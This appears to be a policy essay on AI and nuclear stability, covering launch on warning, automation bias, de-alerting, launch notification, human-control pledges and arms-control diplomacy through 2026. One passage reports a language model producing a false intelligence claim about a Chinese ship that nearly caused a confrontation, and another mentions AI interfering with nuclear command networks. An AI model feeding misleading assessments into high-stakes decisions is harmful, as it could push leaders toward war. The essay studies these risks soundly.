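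Horowitz applies this to conventional war too. AI may make such wars so fast that leaders fear losing before they have time to think about nuclear weapons, and this fear could push them toward launch on warning or toward delegating authority in advance. A country's lead in AI could therefore affect a rival's nuclear posture even if that country never used AI against nuclear forces.

As evidence, Horowitz notes that American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, and that Russia has shown interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers armed with nuclear weapons. He expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to find automation more tempting. But he concedes that it is "hard to make a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" about AI and nuclear stability so soon.

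Older cases partly support Horowitz's theory. As he would predict, the Soviet Union considered automatic retaliation when it was most worried about decapitation, but it apparently rejected the idea. For decades China was much less sure than the United States that it could retaliate, yet it kept its warheads in storage. Insecurity may make automation tempting, but leaders also want to keep control of their weapons. Horowitz acknowledges this, and adds that armed forces want equipment that works and know that algorithms can fail.

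He thinks authoritarian governments may be more tempted because they distrust their own officers. An algorithm cannot join a coup or refuse an order to fire. This could appeal to a leader who has purged his missile commanders, though that leader would then have to trust the engineers who wrote the software.

### Minutes gained and judgment lost

AI in a warning system could make launch on warning safer by giving leaders more time to decide. Horowitz notes that recognizing a missile launch faster could let them think more slowly and carefully. In the earlier calculation for China, an alert four minutes into a submarine attack left leaders about four minutes to decide. If software delivered the alert two minutes sooner, they would have about six. In a 30-minute attack, the same two minutes would extend the decision time only from 19 minutes to 21.

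Whether this reduces the risk depends on what people do with the extra time. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over better evidence, including one's own judgment. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, which Horowitz cites, participants who did a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than those who had no aid. Participants with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its bad advice even when it contradicted their training and other, completely reliable indicators.

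Suppose officers without the software catch 95 percent of the false alarms that reach them, so that 5 percent get through. If they come to trust the software and catch only 80 percent, the share that gets through rises to 20 percent. Even if the software halved the number of false alarms reaching the officers, twice as many would reach the country's leaders. To reduce the risk, the software would have to cut false alarms by more than three-quarters.

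Petrov distrusted the Soviet satellite system in 1983 partly because it was new. An officer whose software had been right for years would have less reason to doubt it, and might also have less practice at checking the data without it.

According to Horowitz, people tend to expect too much of a new technology at first, trust it too little after accidents, and eventually match their expectations to its performance. Too little trust can also be dangerous, since officers might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. But a state that feared an AI leader would be under pressure to install its software early, when overconfidence is most likely.

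Officers would also have trouble learning how much to trust nuclear warning software. They would find out how often it raised false alarms, but not whether it could recognize a real attack unless a war began. Tests with simulated attacks would help only as far as the simulations were accurate.

AI can also mislead leaders before any alarm sounds. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) relays CNN's account of one such case. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Stopping it would not necessarily have led to a war, so the title probably overstates the danger. But the mistake nearly caused a confrontation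 between two nuclear powers, even though people were supervising the model. During such a confrontation, leaders would find a false missile warning harder to dismiss.

Leaders might also not know whether a person had ordered the activity they detected. American and Chinese security experts have warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A state that launched on warning would have to settle that question before its missiles became unusable, while a state that could ride out an attack could keep investigating.

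### What the leader gains and risks

If its rival becomes ready to launch on warning, the AI leader may lose most of the benefit of its better weapons. In the earlier example, the attacker's improvements cut the number of warheads arriving in retaliation from 40 to five if the rival waited. If the rival responded by launching on warning, 56 would arrive. The leader would have spent a great deal on counterforce and defense and would face heavier retaliation than before.

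Launch on warning makes a deliberate strike on the silos less attractive, which is its main benefit for both sides. It also gives the rival a reason to prepare before it is sure of the threat, because the leader's best chance to attack would come after the leader had learned to find the launchers but before the rival was ready to launch on warning.

The leader might still see some value in its improvements, since it could not be sure that the rival would launch in time. If the rival had an even chance of doing so, an average of about 30 warheads would arrive, 10 fewer than before. If the chance of a deliberate nuclear war were one in 1,000 a year, the improvements would spare the leader an average of 0.01 warheads a year. But a mistaken launch of the rival's silo missiles would land about 54 warheads on the leader's territory, even with the better defenses. If the rival's new posture added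 more than about a 1 in 5,400 chance a year of such a launch, the leader would be worse off than without the improvements.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and a leader that thought war was very likely would reach a different answer. So would a leader with a nearly perfect defense, because few warheads would arrive whether its rival launched deliberately or by mistake. Without such a defense, the leader depends on the quality of its rival's satellites, radars and software, and on the judgment of the officers who use them.

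A government may overlook the added risk of a mistaken launch when it decides how to use its lead in AI. Its armed forces can count the launchers they have learned to find and the missiles they expect to intercept, but that risk is harder to estimate because it depends on decisions its rival makes mostly in secret. The government might not learn that its rival had begun to rely on launch on warning until a false alarm brought the two countries close to war.

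## Measures that lengthen the time to decide

An AI leader that wants fewer mistaken launches has to care how its rival's officers handle an alarm. Governments and analysts have proposed many measures to make alarms less dangerous, by making it safer to wait, delaying the launch, preventing false alarms, or keeping people in charge of the decision. A rival can verify some of these measures but has to take others on trust.

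### Making it safe to wait

A government can build submarines, mobile launchers and durable command links without anyone else's agreement, but this takes years, and a country that leads in AI may learn to defeat them in that time. Better command links can also bring new weaknesses. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) warns that replacing old analog equipment in the American command system with digital networks makes the system faster and more resilient, but also exposes it to new attacks through software and in space.

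The stronger state can also limit its own forces. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, as amended in 1974, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union one defensive site each, with at most 100 interceptors. It also restricted large radars, which take years to build and are easy to see from space, so each side could check on the other. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defenses against smaller states. Defense against smaller states is still the strongest argument against such a treaty, though a limit of 100 would have left room for the 44 interceptors the United States was planning in 2016.

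Keeping missile submarines farther from a rival's coast would give the rival's leaders more time to decide. In the earlier calculation, a submarine missile with a 15-minute flight left Chinese leaders about four minutes. A 25-minute flight would leave them about 14. But China could not verify that American submarines were keeping their distance without locating them, and submarines that China could locate would no longer be a secure second-strike force.

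### Slowing the launch

The United States and the Soviet Union lowered their alert levels in 1991 without waiting for a treaty. In September, President George H. W. Bush took American strategic bombers off alert, along with 450 Minuteman II missiles that were due for retirement. Mikhail Gorbachev responded within days by taking about 500 Soviet missiles off alert. To take a missile off alert, technicians can lock a safety switch in its silo, which takes hours to undo across a whole force, or remove its warheads, which takes much longer to reverse. Inspectors can confirm that a missile has no warhead, but it is harder to prove that a switch is still locked after they leave.

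The main objection to taking missiles off alert is that a crisis could start a race to put them back on. In its 2010 nuclear policy review, the Obama administration kept the silo missiles on alert partly because an adversary might attack before missiles taken off alert were ready again. Suppose two states each have 400 silo missiles off alert, with three warheads apiece. The state that starts restoring them a day earlier could have 1,200 warheads ready, enough to aim three at each of the other's silos, while the other had none ready. Both states would know this and want to start early, and each could mistake the other's precautions for preparations to strike.

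Supporters of lower alert reply that a state gains little by restoring its missiles to alert first if the other state has forces that can survive an attack. If the slower state had 500 warheads on submarines at sea, the faster one could destroy every silo and still face those 500. The two states could also agree to restore no more than ten missiles a day. A state that gained a two-day lead by cheating would then have 20 missiles with 60 warheads, enough to threaten only 30 of the other's 400 silos at two warheads per silo.

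This answer works well for the United States but less well for China, whose submarines are weaker. It would fail for any state whose submarines an AI leader could track. Barrett and his colleagues attributed about half of the average risk of a mistaken launch to crises, so even without a race, lowering alert levels could remove at most the other half if the measure lapsed whenever a crisis began.

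A government can instead keep its missiles ready but refuse to launch until nuclear explosions confirm the attack, as Soviet planners apparently did. A faulty chip or training tape cannot cause a nuclear explosion, so this rule would have prevented a launch in every false alarm described earlier. A nuclear accident or terrorist bomb during a false alarm could still mislead leaders, though they could wait for several explosions to guard against this. The strongest objection, as in the Soviet case, is that an attacker can time its warheads to land together. Outsiders also cannot verify a rule that exists only in secret procedures.

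Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, suggested a public commitment of this kind in *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015). He urged the American and Russian presidents to give up launch on warning together and to stop practicing it. He thought neither country would lose any deterrence, because both had forces that could survive a first strike. He conceded that nobody could yet verify the promise, but pointed out that the two countries trusted their earlier decisions not to aim missiles at each other without being able to verify them. That precedent is weak, because crews can reload the old targets very quickly.

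Stopping the exercises may be the more useful part of the proposal. Crews who never practice launching within minutes will become slower at it, which partly answers Podvig's objection that a promise leaves the capability intact. But drills for launching after the first explosions look much the same to outside observers, so a rival might not be able to tell which kind had stopped.

A state gains one advantage when rivals cannot verify its promise to give up launch on warning. If its president sincerely gives it up, a false alarm should no longer lead to a launch, while rivals that doubt the promise are still deterred to some extent. Those rivals benefit less from the promise because they will keep worrying about false alarms on the other side.

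Dvorkin hoped that if relations improved, the two countries could later verify the promise by reducing readiness in stages under New START, a treaty that limited their long-range nuclear forces but has since expired. His claim about deterrence would also become doubtful for Russia if a leader in AI could find most of Russia's mobile launchers.

Leaders can also order a delayed retaliation that they can still cancel. A president who feared losing communications could order submarines to fire in 12 hours unless a cancellation arrived. If the alarm was false, no attack would have damaged the communications, so the cancellation would very probably get through. If the attack was real and destroyed the command system, the submarines would still fire. The closest precedent is the Soviet preliminary command, which also let leaders make part of the decision early without launching anything.

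This arrangement would not save the silo missiles, and a submarine that missed the cancellation for some ordinary reason could start a war. Requiring a further signal to confirm the launch would remove that danger, but an attacker could then prevent retaliation by blocking the signal. A rival could not verify either version.

### Preventing and catching false alarms

Governments can prevent some false alarms by announcing missile tests in advance. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of tests of their long-range land-based and submarine-launched missiles, including the launch and impact areas. This is easy to verify because each country can see whether a launch matches the notice. China and Russia made a similar agreement in 2009, but the United States and China have not. The notice has to reach the radar operators, and notice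 of the Norwegian rocket launch in 1995 probably did not.

An attacker could disguise its first missiles as an announced test. A test involves only a few missiles, so it could not hide a strike on hundreds of silos, but one disguised warhead exploding at high altitude might damage radars and communications. Launch notification also does not prevent false alarms caused by faults inside warning computers, which were behind the worst American alarms.

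Sharing sensor data would help with more kinds of mistake. Around New Year 2000, when officials feared that computers would misread the date, Russian officers spent several weeks at an air base in Colorado watching American warning data alongside American officers. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a permanent joint center in Moscow, but it never opened. The two governments argued for years over taxes and legal liability, and then relations worsened.

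Such a center would be much less useful in a crisis between its two members. Each would report that it had launched nothing whether or not it was attacking, so the report should not change the other's estimate of the chance of an attack. Officers who could examine the raw data would learn more, but they would have to be sure that their hosts had not altered it, and an AI leader might be very good at altering it. Shared data is more useful in quiet times, or when a third country has launched something. Better data might also make leaders more willing to act on warning alone.

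A state's own second sensor is more useful in a crisis than its rival's reassurance, although waiting for the sensor's data uses up some of the time to decide. AI might recover some of that time, but Messmer (2025) warns in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that a system that works well in peacetime might misread signals in a nuclear crisis.

### Keeping people in charge

At a summit in Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). Messmer would extend the commitment to every nuclear-armed state, or have leaders make separate statements if they cannot agree on a joint one.

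New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the pledge "low-hanging fruit" because leaders were unlikely to hand this decision to a computer anyway. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly argues that authoritarian leaders are even less willing than elected ones to give up such power. Leaders' reluctance makes the pledge more believable, but it also means the pledge changes little.

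The statement also covers only decisions to use nuclear weapons, not AI elsewhere in the command system, as RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out. A president who trusted a mistaken AI assessment and ordered a launch three minutes later would still have complied with the statement. Every war in the earlier risk formula begins with a human decision, so keeping a human in charge can prevent one only if that person has the time and evidence to question the alarm.

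Verification is another problem. In Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, the political scientist Sheena Greitens asks how meaningful such commitments are when it is "really hard to verify any use of AI" in nuclear command. Governments may also mean different things by them. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, compared China, India and the United States and found official policies so unclear that it had to rely on technical and media reports to see where people might be exercising control.

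In September 2026 two members of a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University made more detailed proposals, which AsiaOne reported. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command system. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted red lines against AI attacking such systems autonomously or deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that both governments would use the term for the same practices.

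These rules would reduce the chance that a malfunctioning program starts a crisis. But as reported, they would still let a person order a cyberattack on a nuclear command system, which could damage the victim's ability to retaliate just as much. A ban on all such attacks would be more reassuring but even harder to verify, because spies want access to the same networks.

Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, through which one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University is skeptical of hotlines with China. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, and she expects they would need days to agree on a reply. A hotline could still help with an incident that develops slowly, but it would be little help to a president with ten minutes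 left to decide. AsiaOne reports that neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

### Diplomacy by December 2026

New START expired in February 2026, leaving the American and Russian arsenals without any treaty limits. President Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits while they negotiated, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) described reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. In late September the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin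 Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

The United States and China made slightly more progress when Xi visited Washington that month. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, and says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". It mentions no agreement on launch notification. The two governments also described their relationship as one of "strategic stability", but the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* explains that China uses the phrase as much for politics and economics as for the military balance.

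Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19. Their joint declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear war. The leaders repeated that it "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports Putin's statement afterward that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions. The three countries have been in a dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on arms control.

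Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement goes beyond the 2024 statement by also covering conventional operations, but Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it will work. None of these agreements has yet given leaders more time to decide. The memorandum on crisis communication comes closest, because it could help officers explain an incident before it sets off an alarm.

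Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants the five countries to freeze their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles. This would affect launch on warning most in China. Most of China's silo missiles appear to have no warheads fitted, so the promise would keep China from launching them on warning. Chinese leaders would probably consider this unfair, because the United States and Russia loaded their missiles long ago.

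### Whether a secure rival is good for the leader

An AI leader that helps a rival feel secure gives up some of its ability to limit the damage from a nuclear attack. A rival that is sure it can retaliate may also be more willing to start a conventional war, a problem strategists call the stability-instability paradox. Such a war would be fought closer to the leader's allies than to the leader itself.

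But an insecure rival is more likely to use nuclear weapons once a conventional war has begun. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance a year of starting a regional war, and one in five such wars becomes nuclear because its leaders fear losing their missiles. The chance of nuclear war is then 0.2 percent a year. If the rival felt secure, it might start wars one and a half times as often, but perhaps only one in ten would become nuclear, making the chance 0.15 percent. Conventional wars would be more common and nuclear wars less common, even before counting false alarms. But if security made regional wars three times as common, the chance of nuclear war would rise to 0.3 percent.

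Nobody knows these figures, but a leader whose defenses would let even a few warheads through probably has an interest in reassuring the rival. The leader could do so without giving the rival everything it wants, for example by leaving the rival's nuclear forces alone while still defending allies with conventional forces.

### What an AI leader could credibly promise

A leading state that wanted to reassure its rival would struggle to prove that it was not using software to find the rival's launchers. It could show inspectors one program and secretly run another, or hide a copy of the forbidden software on a small drive. The satellites and models it used to track ships or crops might also be able to find missile launchers. The rival would therefore have to assume that the search was continuing.

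Limits on hardware would be more credible, and they could protect the rival even if the leader secretly kept the software. In the earlier example, an attacker that found most of the mobile launchers could prevent retaliation only if it could also intercept the surviving missiles. A verified limit on interceptors would therefore preserve some of the rival's ability to retaliate, without anyone inspecting the tracking software. Limits on underwater drones could similarly help protect submarines, though drones are easier to hide than interceptor satellites.

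The leader could also give up an advantage in a way it could not easily reverse, by telling the rival how the rival's launchers were being found. The rival could then change how it hid them. It would have reason to believe the warning if it could check the weakness itself, though it might suspect the leader of keeping a better method secret. Armed forces would hate to reveal such a method, with some justification, since they might need it in a war.

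A hardware limit's credibility also depends on how quickly the leader could break it. Suppose a treaty allows 100 interceptors and the leader needs 400 to threaten its rival's retaliation. A factory that builds ten a month would take 30 months to build the other 300, which might give the rival time to add warheads or decoys. If AI raised production to 100 a month, the same build-up would take three months, and the rival might have no quick response except launch on warning. The treaty would then have to cover the factories, as well as large radars or other parts that still took years to build.
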